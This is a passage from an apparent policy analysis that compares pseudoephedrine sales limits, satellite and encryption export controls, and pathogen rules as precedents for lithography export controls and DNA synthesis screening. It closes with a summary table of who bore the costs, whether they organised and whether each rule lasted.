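Some of the gain was temporary. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *GAO study and consumer polls find conflicting results in limiting pseudoephedrine access* (2013) reports that Congress's audit office found the number of laboratories discovered had later risen again. One cause was "smurfing", in which many people each buy a legal amount and pool it.

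Dobkin and colleagues say they did not measure the burden on people with colds. That burden depends heavily on the form of the rule. As a rough calculation, if 10 million buyers each lose five minutes at the counter and their time is worth $20 an hour, the cost is about $17 million. If each needs a $100 doctor's visit to get a prescription, the cost is $1 billion. Oregon adopted a prescription requirement in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010, according to Tong, Liu and colleagues. HuffPost (2012) reports that critics of Oregon's rule cited a 1992 study which found that over-the-counter cold and allergy remedies prevented 1.6 million doctor's visits a year. That figure covers far more than pseudoephedrine, so it overstates how many visits one state's rule could have added.

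Manufacturers also gave many customers a worse product. They replaced pseudoephedrine with phenylephrine to keep their medicines on open shelves, and millions of people bought the reformulated pills instead of going to the counter. In 2023, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that phenylephrine doesn't relieve nasal congestion when swallowed.

People with colds never organised, as Olson's theory would predict for a large group with small losses, but the manufacturers' trade association helped fund a study critical of prescription rules, according to Reason. The limits on counter sales have now lasted two decades, while Oregon and Mississippi both dropped their heavier prescription requirements at the start of 2022. This is the clearest support in the four cases for the idea that more burdensome controls don't last as long. However, it comes from only two states, and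 the prescription requirement may also have lost support because Mexican methamphetamine was so plentiful.

### How far the comparisons hold

Satellite export controls are the closest precedent for lithography controls. In both cases a few exporters lost large sales and lobbied through well-connected organisations, and some customers tried to avoid American suppliers. Chinese chipmakers that ask toolmakers to remove US citizens from their supply chains want much the same thing as buyers of "ITAR-free" satellites.

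But European companies already built good satellites in 1999, whereas nobody outside ASML can make a working EUV machine for sale. The satellite rule also burdened sales to allies, and Congress relaxed it while keeping the ban on China, which is the target of the lithography controls. The precedent therefore suggests that ASML could win easier licences for Taiwan or South Korea but has little reason to expect relief for its Chinese customers.

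Limits on encryption resemble the controls on immersion lithography machines because both set a technical threshold, and ordinary users also want products above it. But encryption is much easier to copy. A programmer could send strong encryption abroad in seconds, while China has spent many years and a great deal of public money trying to copy lithography machines.

The pathogen rules are the closest match for DNA screening, since they burden many of the same researchers and depend on checking who has a legitimate use. They suggest that scientists will accept a burdensome control if they believe in its purpose and have the money to comply. But a select agent laboratory carries the burden every day, while screening takes up a researcher's time mainly when a company flags an order. The pathogen rules also came with a surge of research funding, whereas NSTM-6 threatens to take funding away.

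Pseudoephedrine limits also resemble screening in that they check a huge number of harmless purchases to stop a few dangerous ones. They worked best against small producers, just as screening is expected to work best against unsophisticated buyers. Someone could split an order for a dangerous sequence among several DNA suppliers, much as smurfers split their pseudoephedrine purchases among stores. The main difference is that pathogens have no mass market comparable to methamphetamine's, in which users pay for a steady supply and closing one source makes others more profitable.

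The cases suggest, but can't establish, that a control is more likely to be relaxed when it makes exporters lose sales to foreign competitors. Both export controls faced organised opposition, and foreign competitors were present in both cases, so these cases can't show which mattered more. All four cases are also well known because people disputed or studied them, and controls that worked or lapsed without attracting attention would be much harder to find.

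| | Pathogen rules | Satellites | Encryption | Pseudoephedrine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bore the cost? | Researchers and their institutions | Satellite makers and small suppliers | Software companies and their customers | People with colds, shops and manufacturers |
| How large was it? | Perhaps 1.5 to 3.7 times the cost per paper | About $0.6 billion a year in reported lost sales, disputed | Perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year | Never fully measured; small per purchase without a prescription |
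| Did they organise? | Yes, mostly to adjust the rules | Yes, for repeal | Yes, for repeal | Manufacturers did; patients didn't |
| Did the rule last? | Yes, with a stricter top tier added | Relaxed after about 14 years, except for China | Largely lifted in 2000 | Sales limits did; prescription rules didn't |
| Did substitutes grow? | No clear sign | Some, but briefly | Yes, though partly for other reasons | Yes, probably imports from Mexico |
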